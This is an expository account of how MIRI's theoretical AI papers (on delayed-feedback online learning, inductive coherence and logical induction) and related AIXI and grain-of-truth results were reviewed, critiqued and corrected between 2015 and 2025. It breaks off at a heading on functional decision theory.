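- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy
- "Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor
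- logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, which MIRI had not yet written up and presented in person

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result. Soares's fifth choice was a paper on the grain-of-truth problem, which asks whether agents can learn about one another without ruling out the strategies the others actually use. Open Philanthropy counted the first two papers separately and did not include the grain-of-truth paper. Soares had given that paper at least a 40 percent chance of a good external reception, higher than for any of the papers the external reviewers received.

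Open Philanthropy published nine reviews, five external and four internal, covering the three finished papers. It did not publish reviews of Kosoy's draft or of logical induction, and one of the four advisers did not give permission to publish.

### Learning from results that arrive late

"Asymptotic Convergence" is about a program that tries to predict long computations by learning from shorter ones. The program must decide which forecasters on a list to follow. It makes a prediction in each round, but the outcome may arrive much later, and the delays can grow without limit.

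A common approach is to follow whichever forecaster has the smallest total loss so far. This can fail, as a version of the paper's example shows. Suppose the rounds come in batches of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One toss of a fair coin sets every outcome in a batch, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the outcomes arrive only when the batch ends. One forecaster always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and a third always predicts 1/2, which is the best possible prediction. The loss is the square of the error.

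Suppose the 1,000-round batch comes up heads. The forecaster that always predicts 1 loses nothing in that batch and at most 110 in the two earlier ones. The forecaster that predicts 1/2 loses 0.25 in every round, or 277.5 in all. A program that follows the forecaster with the smallest total loss will therefore predict 1 for the next 10,000 rounds, although the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads. Its expected loss in those rounds is 0.5 per round, twice what it would be if it predicted 1/2.

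The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on selected rounds. It picks a round in which their predictions differ by more than a set margin, waits for the outcome, and then looks for another such round. In the example it picks one round per batch, so a batch of 10,000 counts no more than a batch of 10. On those rounds, always predicting 1 gives an average loss of 0.5 and predicting 1/2 gives 0.25, so the better forecaster eventually has the lower total loss. EvOp follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best.

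The main result, Theorem 5, concerns a forecaster *f* that is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence of rounds. This means that, given everything observed so far, no other prediction has a lower expected loss. If *f* is on EvOp's list, makes infinitely many predictions and almost surely gets to see all their outcomes, then with probability 1

|loss of EvOp in round *s*ₙ − loss of *f* in round *s*ₙ| → 0 as *n* → ∞,

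where *s*₁, *s*₂, … are the rounds in which *f* makes a prediction. The loss function must be strongly convex, which means that it curves enough for each round to have a single best prediction. Squared error meets this condition. The theorem does not say how soon EvOp will do well, and the paper's separate bounds on the waiting time are very weak.

### The objections to Lemma 7

Two lemmas support the theorem. Lemma 7 states that the Bayes-optimal forecaster's worst score stays below some limit. Lemma 8 states that any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with the optimal one by a fixed amount has a score that gets worse without limit. EvOp must therefore end up following forecasters that agree with the optimal one.

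To prove Lemma 7, one has to show that a rival cannot build up a large lead by luck. For the *i*th selected round, let Gᵢ be everything observed before the round, and let Hᵢ be everything observed by the time its outcome is known. The proof splits the rival's gain in that round into a chance part *r*ᵢ, which should average zero given Gᵢ, and a penalty *v*ᵢ for differing from the best prediction. Let S be the sum of *r*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ over a fixed number of rounds. Lemma 10 gives the bound

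P(S ≥ M) ≤ e^(−*b*M)

for any fixed threshold M, where *b* is a positive constant. It requires the sequence G₁, H₁, G₂, H₂, … to be a Markov chain, so that, given the latest entry, the earlier ones do not help predict the next.

One external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection wrote that the validity of the results "cannot be established" from the proof as written. The reviewer made three main objections but suspected that someone could repair the proof with considerable effort.

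The reviewer first questioned whether *r*ᵢ averages zero given Gᵢ. If two forecasters stop disagreeing, EvOp stops selecting rounds for them, and the proof fills the remaining places in the sequence with the complete record of all observations. Anyone who sees that G₃ is not the complete record therefore learns that at least three rounds were selected. The number of selected rounds is random and can depend on later outcomes, so knowing this might reveal something about the third outcome. A list of fair coin tosses that stops just before the first tails has the same fault, because every toss on the list must be heads.

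The reviewer also objected that the proof applies Lemma 10 to a random threshold, but the lemma holds only for fixed ones. The reviewer's example uses S as its own threshold. Suppose there is one round, in which *r* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and *v* is 0.5. Then S is either 0.5 or −1.5, and *b* is 1. For the fixed threshold 0.5, the probability that S ≥ 0.5 is 0.5, which is within the lemma's bound of e^(−0.5), about 0.61. If the threshold is S instead, the probability that S ≥ S is 1, but the formula still gives 0.61 when *r* is +1.

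The threshold in the proof was Λ + *ct*ₙ, where Λ is a fixed lead, *c* is a small constant that EvOp subtracts for each selected round, and *t*ₙ is the number of selected rounds whose outcomes have arrived by time *n*. Because *t*ₙ depends on the observations, the threshold is random.

The reviewer suggested a remedy, which was to apply the bound separately for each fixed number of rounds *t*. If the rival's lead ever reaches Λ, then for some *t* the sum S over the first *t* rounds must be at least Λ + *ct*. Adding the bounds for all *t* gives

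e^(−*b*Λ) + e^(−*b*(Λ+*c*)) + e^(−*b*(Λ+2*c*)) + … = e^(−*b*Λ) / (1 − e^(−*bc*)).

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, the chance that the rival ever leads by 10 is below 1 in 2,000, and it keeps falling as Λ grows.

The third objection was that the paper asserted the Markov property without proving it. The reviewer thought standard arguments about fair games might avoid the need for it. Similar problems affected Lemma 8, whose proof uses the same sequence and random number of rounds.

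### What the other reviewers noticed

The paper's other external reviewer also distrusted the proofs, complaining of "hand-waving", but did not mention Lemma 7. This reviewer noted that Definition 3 referred to a subsequence without specifying which one, and disputed the example that motivates EvOp. Regret is the difference between a forecaster's total loss and the lowest total on the list. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had argued that it is a poor measure when delays are unbounded, because even an optimal forecaster can have a large average regret. The reviewer believed that the optimal forecaster's expected regret vanishes.

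In the batch example, whether the optimal forecaster has regret depends on when one chooses the rival. If one chooses it before the coin tosses, the optimal forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 a round and the rival's is 0.5, so there is no regret. If one waits until the end of a batch and picks whichever rival did best, the optimal forecaster is behind by more than 0.2 a round on average, however many batches there have been. The paper's point holds for this second measure, regret against the best forecaster in hindsight.

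The external reviewers in Open Philanthropy's collection also disagreed about the paper's novelty and difficulty. The reviewer who disputed the example knew of no other work on unbounded delays and thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. That estimate rested partly on a misreading, since the review describes the main result as a proof that the algorithm terminates in finite time, whereas Theorem 5 is about convergence.

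The reviewer who examined Lemma 7 estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly. This reviewer also cited earlier work on unbounded delays and said the paper had wrongly described a 2013 result by Joulani, György and Szepesvári as requiring bounded delays. That result guarantees low average regret if the delays up to time *t* grow more slowly than *t*. It does not cover the batch example, where about 90 percent of outcomes so far are still missing just before a long batch ends.

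The same reviewer asked why the paper had not tried exponentially weighted averaging, a simple method that gives forecasters more weight the smaller their past losses. Soares replied that the paper's example was designed to defeat it. After the example's 1,000-round batch, the forecaster that always predicts 1 leads the optimal one by at least 167.5, so the method will give the leader almost all the weight.

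The internal reviewer judged the paper's technical quality reasonable and did not report a gap. In notes included with the review, the reviewer wrote that they could not see how "Theorem 1" could be true, then guessed that it might hold because each round has only one optimal prediction. The reviewer stopped taking notes soon afterwards. "Theorem 1" was probably Theorem 5, numbered differently in the draft under review. Only one of the three published reviews of this paper identified the faulty steps.

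### Predictions and a correction

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, asked MIRI to predict how they would go. Soares wrote of "Asymptotic Convergence": "I'd be quite surprised if people said the result was incorrect". Soares made an exception for typos and added that serious technical flaws in any of the papers would also be surprising.

The narrower prediction held, because the reviewer had not called the theorem false, but the reviewer had found important problems in a main ingredient of the proof. In September 2016 Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor posted an erratum, and MIRI added its clarifications to the preprint. Open Philanthropy's collection links to the paper's second version on arXiv. The fourth version is dated 7 September 2016, the day after MIRI announced the grant.

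According to Soares, the clarifications confirmed that Gᵢ and Hᵢ depend only on the observations available by the relevant round, and that the sequence is a Markov chain. Both claims follow from the definitions. EvOp decides whether to select a round by looking only at earlier observations. If G₃ is not the complete record, there was a third selected round, but one can already tell this from the observations made before that round. The Markov property holds because each entry contains all the observations in the entries before it. Anyone who has the latest entry can reconstruct the earlier ones, so the earlier ones add no information about what comes next.

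The answer about G₃ relies on the theorem's assumption that every outcome eventually becomes known. EvOp scores a selected round only once its outcome is known. If the outcome of a coin toss became known only when it was heads, the scored tosses would all be heads, and the reviewer's objection would be correct.

In his reply, Soares quotes the objection about the random threshold but does not answer it. The reviewer's own remedy deals with it without changing the theorem. Neither the collection of reviews nor Soares's comments show that a reviewer confirmed the repaired proof. The fault was therefore a gap in the proof with a plausible repair, and nobody gave a counterexample to the theorem.

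### How much the theorem supports

The reviewer who examined Lemma 7 also suspected an overclaim. On its website, MIRI had announced an algorithm that eventually gives the right probabilities to "every predictable subsequence of observations, in a specific technical sense". The reviewer doubted that this was a correct reading of Theorem 5. If all the computations are of one kind, an ordinary learner will eventually see enough outcomes despite the delays. If they are of several kinds, the learner needs some information to tell them apart.

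Soares answered that the aim was to observe all computations as they finish and learn to predict the predictable ones. The algorithm would observe which machine had halted, when, and what it had output. He acknowledged that the task was still very difficult and that the paper had to make very strong assumptions.

The announcement is accurate only if "predictable" means that a Bayes-optimal forecaster for the subsequence is already on the list and that all the subsequence's outcomes arrive. Theorem 5 is about outcomes drawn at random, whereas the output of a computation is fixed. Applying the theorem to computations would require a definition of when a fixed sequence looks random to forecasters with limited computing power, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor did not have a satisfactory one. The reviewer found it almost self-defeating to use unlimited computing power and infinitely many forecasters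 on a problem caused by a shortage of computing power.

### The reviews of "Inductive Coherence"

"Inductive Coherence", originally called "Uniform Coherence", is about a program M that estimates the probabilities of mathematical sentences. Given a number *n* and a sentence φ, M returns an estimate M(*n*, φ). As *n* grows, the estimates for each sentence approach a limit, and these limits form a coherent probability distribution. The paper defines a stronger kind of coherence, which also requires M(*n*, φₙ) to approach a limit whenever each sentence φₙ in a sequence implies the next. It proves that some program meets this definition.

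One external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection thought the theorems seemed correct but did not find them very interesting. The reviewer saw no reason to focus on sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The program's running time is double-exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. A user who has to stop the program early also has no assurance that the current estimate is close to its limit. The reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could decide whether the estimate was within a given distance of the limit.

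The suspicion is correct for any distance below one half, for the same reason that no program can approximate Christiano's probability function. If the algorithm existed, one could run M until the algorithm accepted its estimate, and so separate the sentences that Peano arithmetic proves from those it refutes, which no program can do.

The same reviewer asked what the limit means for a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, and saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. The paper's other external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm assigned sensible probabilities and older methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one involving Peano arithmetic's infinitely many induction axioms. Some older methods treat these axioms as independent, so the probability that all of them are true is zero. If each axiom had a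 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that the first 1,000 were all true would already be about 1 in 23,000. A reasoner using such a method cannot assume all the axioms and work out what follows, because it cannot condition on an event with probability zero.

The internal reviewer questioned the paper's relevance to safety. Its guarantees concern what a program does eventually, whereas a real system computes for a finite time and then acts. If M were changed to return 1 for every sentence in its first billion stages and then continue as before, it would still satisfy the definition, but anyone who relied on it during those stages would believe every falsehood. The reviewer preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate the value of its options. Soares also liked that kind of research but expected the machine learning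 community to do it without MIRI.

The internal reviewer also corrected a claim in one of Soares's blog posts, that the axioms of probability require a reasoner to give probability 0 or 1 to any statement it could in principle deduce. The reviewer pointed out that this is true only of coherent distributions, which respect the logical relations between sentences. One can name two variables "φ" and "not φ" and still assign their probabilities independently, because the axioms don't depend on the names. Soares accepted the correction, but added that such a distribution would not help with reasoning about logic.

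### Low significance

Soares said that neither paper was "particularly compelling on its own" and that what mattered was how they fitted together. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations between claims, while EvOp learns from observed patterns. The simplest versions of the two methods were hard to combine, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares had made much the same point in the predictions, so this was not an excuse invented afterwards. But the two papers went through review separately. The internal reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" said the difficulty of reconciling the two might be more interesting than the paper itself, but was "still not super optimistic".

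Soares had expected a lukewarm reception. These were the probabilities Soares gave for the external reviews, with what Open Philanthropy reported or published.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two largely negative reviews |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, unpublished |
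| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One favourable review |

Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' unfavorable general opinion is weak evidence about its progress. The objections to Lemma 7 don't have this problem, because anyone can check them against the proof.

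The internal reviewers' overall ratings were not uniformly negative. One called the HOL paper about as promising as other safety proposals, and the other called it less promising than usual. The ratings for "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" fell between "less promising than usual" and "no special claim to relevance". Open Philanthropy considered the reviewed work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

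Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its reasons for giving anything included its uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values, and the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The grant is therefore poor evidence that the reviewers thought well of the papers.

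Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, had spent about 100 hours during the review trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. In 2017 he posted a personal assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doubted that the work would apply to future machine learning systems and noted that few AI researchers advocated it. Training systems to reason by learning from people seemed more promising to him, but he thought well of MIRI's staff and saw a case for continuing to support them.

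## Optimality claims for AIXI and logical induction, 2015 to 2025

One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" asked how a long-run guarantee helps a system that runs for a finite time and then acts. The same question applies to AIXI and logical induction, two of the best-known constructions in agent foundations. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence, and over the next few years he proved several theorems about its optimality.

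### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers all the environments that a program can simulate. It gives each environment ν a positive weight *w*_ν, usually a larger one if a shorter program can simulate it. Its overall forecast is the mixture

ξ = Σ_ν *w*_ν · ν.

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward under the mixture ξ. Environments that predict its observations badly lose weight in ξ. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

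The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so the weights do too. This hardly matters for pure prediction. When a reasoner uses such weights to predict a computable sequence of bits, switching languages changes the limit on its total errors only by a constant. Nobody had proved a similar theorem for AIXI, whose actions affect what it observes.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy, which is a complete rule for choosing actions, is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights *w*_ν. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure.

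### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one, and every policy meets this condition.

1. After some sequence of observations that both policies can reach, they choose differently while future rewards still count. Say A goes left and B goes right.
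2. Consider an environment that reproduces this sequence, then pays 1 forever if the agent goes left and 0 forever if it does anything else.
3. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The environment needs to store only a finite sequence and one action, so a program can simulate it even if no program can compute A. An agent that presses the same key forever is therefore Pareto optimal. Hutter's 2002 theorem is still true, but it is not evidence that AIXI acts well. The fault is a misformalization, because the definition admits every policy once the list of environments includes one that favours each possible choice.

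### A prior that prevents exploration

Leike and Hutter also constructed weights that make AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. Let A be a computable policy, such as "do nothing". Let H be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows A, but pays 0 forever after the first departure from A. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½H + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ meets the definition of a universal mixture.

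While AIXI follows A, H and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If ε is 0.1, H keeps a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. Departing from A then has a 91 percent chance of earning nothing and otherwise earns at most 1, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09. AIXI sticks to A as long as it expects A to earn more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter called this a dogmatic prior because AIXI never departs from A to test whether H is false.

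Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake, and A gets one bit in three right. With a dogmatic prior for A, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, the threat does not affect its choices and it predicts well.

The intelligence score has a related weakness, because AIXI has the highest score only if the examiner uses AIXI's own weights. For example, an environment might give a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

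Requiring a short translation between the chosen programming language and some reference language does little to exclude such weights. For ε = 0.001, the language behind the dogmatic prior can run any program written in the ordinary language with only 10 extra bits. A translation the other way must describe A, but this description is short if A is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter considered their bad priors unnatural, but pointed out that someone would still have to choose the reference language.

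They reviewed the other proposed senses of optimality as well.

| Sense of "optimal" | Status for AIXI |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Every policy has it |
| Highest intelligence score | Depends on the weights |
| Self-optimizing | No policy has this property across all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality: the shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero | No policy has it across all computable environments |
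| Weak asymptotic optimality: the average shortfall over time shrinks to zero | Some policies have it, but AIXI does not |

Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that no known optimality result for AIXI was both nontrivial and independent of the prior weights it assigns to environments. Some earlier results still hold. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, though not of policies it never tries. Far-sighted Bayesian agents can learn to act optimally in environments where no mistake is permanent.

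The remedy is to make the agent explore more. Thompson sampling, for example, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then picks again. But an agent that must eventually do well in every environment has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the weak standard by falling into a trap, because the best behavior inside the trap may be easy to learn and earn very little reward. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard would be.

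Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), added a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited time and proof length, from taking any action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still introduces AIXI with the older description, listing Pareto optimality and self-optimization among its "nice optimality results", then cites Leike and Hutter for the fact that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

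### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI also has difficulty when its environment contains another agent like it. It considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can compute AIXI, so in general it does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

Game theorists already knew this difficulty as the grain of truth problem. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players in an infinitely repeated game have such beliefs and respond to them optimally, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching strategy alone. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses of players who believe the others' strategies come from that class.

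Kalai and Lehrer described a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round and then defects, but it defects forever as soon as anyone else does. A player who expects to face one of these strategies has a best response in the same class. This property is harder to achieve in larger classes because each player's best response depends on predictions about the others, whose actions depend on their predictions about the first player. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no rich class would have this property.

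Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the missing tool, the reflective oracle, in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. One can ask a reflective oracle whether a given program outputs "heads" with probability greater than *p*, even if that program consults the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability equals *p*.

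The oracle's randomness prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs heads with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. The program would always output tails if the oracle always answered yes, and always output heads if the oracle always answered no, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

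Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), one of the papers that MIRI offered Open Philanthropy for its review. They considered the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate. For a broad class of priors over these environments, a program with the same oracle can also compute the Bayes-optimal policy. Each agent's prior therefore covers environments that contain other agents of this kind. They also proved that agents approach equilibrium when they use Thompson sampling, even in games whose rules they do not know.

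### What the 2025 paper corrected

Leike and Taylor returned to the problem nine years later with Hutter and Cole Wyeth. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), they wrote that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about Bayesian players who maximize expected reward, whereas the 2016 convergence proof was about players who use Thompson sampling. The 2016 paper suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of strategies. It also wrongly stated that the players must know that the others are Bayesian.

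The new paper fills this gap for repeated games with known, computable payoffs. Its main step is to construct a single strategy ζ, itself in the class, such that for every strategy π in the class there is a positive constant *c* with

ζ(*x*) ≥ *c* · π(*x*)

for every sequence of moves *x*. A player who models each opponent as ζ can never rule out what the opponent really does, so the player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The natural choice for ζ is a weighted average of all the strategies in the class. But the weights that researchers usually take from program lengths add up to less than 1, and nobody knew whether a program with the oracle could sample from the resulting average. Wyeth and colleagues solved this with a program that refers to its own code and uses the oracle's forecast of its own behaviour to fill in the missing probability. Since each player's best response to ζ is also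 in the class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

Thompson sampling needs the stricter condition that the weights add up to exactly 1. If they added up to 0.9, the agent would have a 10 percent chance of failing to pick any environment, and the method does not define what it should do in that case. Wyeth and colleagues also dropped the 2016 paper's phrase "lower semicomputable with oracle access" because it could mislead. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, and being able to sample from a distribution may not guarantee this when the oracle answers at random.

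The result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it relies on how the oracle handles ties. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. A player who maximizes expected reward has no reason to do this unless heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if a tiny random amount is added to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur and the players fail to reach equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues exclude such perturbations by allowing only countably many games. Their oracle also fills in the probabilities of programs that never halt, so it can make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

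All the players must share one oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues found hard to justify for real agents. They suggested that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A suitable oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to it but cannot compute how close they are. The 2016 paper's claim about Kalai and Lehrer's problem was an overclaim when it appeared, because the proof was missing. Most of the people who eventually supplied the proof had worked on AIXI or on the original paper.

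The same paper corrected the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions from experience instead of planning them. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's policy belonged to the class of policies it considers possible. They did not construct a class for which this was true, but reflective oracles provide one.

Wyeth and colleagues also found an error in the 2023 paper's formula for the value of an action, because the formula leaves out what the action reveals about the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent is unsure whether it is diligent or lazy. Starting a long task is evidence that it is diligent and will finish, so starting is worth more than the formula implies. The formula would make Self-AIXI reason partly like a causal decision theorist, although the rest of the paper treats Self-AIXI as an evidential one,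 so they judged that it was probably not the intended definition. They left another of the paper's conditions unproved.

### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, addressed uncertainty about mathematics and described a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. It grew out of the attempt to combine "Inductive Coherence" with the paper on unbounded delays.

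A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day *n*, the reasoner sets a price P*ₙ*(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell at that price. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices so far. It must compute its orders for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some power of *n*, and the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that agrees with the list so far and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its possible losses over all time are bounded but its possible gains are not. A market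 that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor.

The continuity rule deals with self-reference. Let χ be the sentence "χ's price is less than 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a buyer profits. If it is 50 cents or more, χ is false and a seller profits. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. A trader that switches continuously must have some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

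Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover. Their algorithm lists all the possible traders and combines them, with limited budgets, into one large trader. It adds more traders from the list each day. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The total gain over all time is therefore at most

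1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can. The paper derives many properties from the criterion, including these:

- The price of each sentence approaches a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, the reasoner learns to give the *n*th theorem a high probability by day *n*, often long before anyone proves it.
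- If late digits of π are hard to predict, the probability that the *n*th digit is 7 approaches 10 percent.
- The reasoner learns what its own current probabilities are, and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

Suppose a logical inductor's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* were below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the prover published that theorem, and then buy a share of another theorem priced below 90 cents. It would never risk more than 90 cents at a time and would make at least 10 cents on each share, so its gains would have no limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price falls below 90 cents only finitely many times, though the argument doesn't show when the last time occurs.

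### What a reasoner knows when it stops

The blogger nostalgebraist took up this point in a critique that a reader linked on MIRI's research forum. Nostalgebraist joined the discussion there as IAFF User 240 and argued that the criterion is too weak to pick out algorithms that do well in a finite time. It covers whether a trader can make unlimited profits, but not how quickly the market corrects the mistake the trader exploits. On any given day the algorithm has considered only finitely many traders, and a user cannot tell whether the relevant one is among them. If the program were changed to stop adding traders after an astronomically large number, it would no longer satisfy the criterion, but nobody alive would ever see a different output.

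The critic compared two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the curve's slope to improve each guess, while the other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both eventually produce guesses as close to the answer as desired, so a theorem that guarantees only this does not distinguish a useful method from a useless one.

In the thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, Vanessa Kosoy, who had generalized the result to forecasting, answered that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic and that the algorithm was never meant to be practical. Kosoy considered the algorithm a proof that certain standards can be met at all, and hoped efficient versions would follow for restricted problems. Kosoy agreed that the exploitation criterion is weak in itself, but thought proving it was a necessary step towards stronger results.

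Another commenter found the analogy with computer science too generous. A slow algorithm may suggest a faster one, but no program can compute, for every sentence, how long to run a logical inductor before its probability is within, say, 0.1 of the limit. The reason is the same one that prevents any program from approximating Christiano's probability function. The paper's subtler guarantees, such as those about patterns, may hold long before the probabilities settle, but they too are guaranteed only "eventually".

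In a third reply, a commenter defended the criterion by arguing that nobody could meet a much stricter one. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true and the reasoner has no way to tell them apart, so it prices each at about a tenth of a cent. A trader with the right answer written into its code will multiply its money a thousandfold. Because each such answer is written into some trader's code, there is no date after which all traders stop making large profits. However, the paper's algorithm does limit how much each trader can ever win, in proportion to the inverse of its starting budget. A trader that starts with a thousandth of the money can multiply it roughly a thousandfold at most. Giving larger budgets to simpler traders could therefore limit the harm from simple mistakes. The commenter thought a practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like a logical inductor, because finding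 the right prices each day is so hard.

As this reply points out, the critic's argument leaves out the limit on total winnings, which is a finite guarantee. But the limit does not determine when the winnings occur, so a user who stops the program on day 1,000 still does not know whether the costly mistakes are over. Nobody in the exchange disputed the theorems, and the critic said the objection was to the paper's informal arguments for their importance.

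Garrabrant and colleagues had stated the main limits themselves. They proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Soares described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)" in MIRI's *New paper* (2016). The logical induction paper's abstract is easier to misread because it says that the reasoner learns some facts "in a timely manner". A reader could take this to mean that learning is fast, which would be an overclaim. In the paper, the phrase means that the reasoner's belief about the *n*th sentence is accurate on day *n* once *n* is large enough.

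Readers later noticed that a reasoner able to post the limiting prices every day would fail the criterion that led to those prices. The limiting prices are positive for every sentence that the prover will never refute, so a trader could safely look for sentences with very low positive prices. It could spend half a dollar on shares at 25 cents, a quarter at about 6 cents, an eighth at about 1.6 cents, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total, but the number of shares it bought would double each time, and no proof would ever rule out that they pay. One researcher found this puzzling but not damning, and reported an unpublished proof that a weaker criterion, which the limiting prices do satisfy, is equivalent to the original for algorithms that work with every theorem prover.

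### The conference version and an outside review

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a much shorter version of the preprint, appeared at a 2017 conference on rationality and knowledge. It calls logical induction a "partial solution" to the problem in its title. The preprint has gone through at least five versions, and the fifth states the same criterion and existence theorem as the conference paper. Unlike the work on grains of truth, neither text narrows the central claim.

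Open Philanthropy reassessed MIRI in October 2017, when it granted the institute $3.75 million over three years. It reported that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. In its earlier investigation, it had found no one comparably qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It called the review a significant reason to think better of the research, but did not name the reviewer or say which proofs, if any, the reviewer had checked.

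## Functional decision theory before philosophy referees, from 2017

The main paper on functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A philosopher who refereed it for a journal later posted much of the report on a blog, so FDT was examined more publicly than logical induction.

### Setting the output instead of the act

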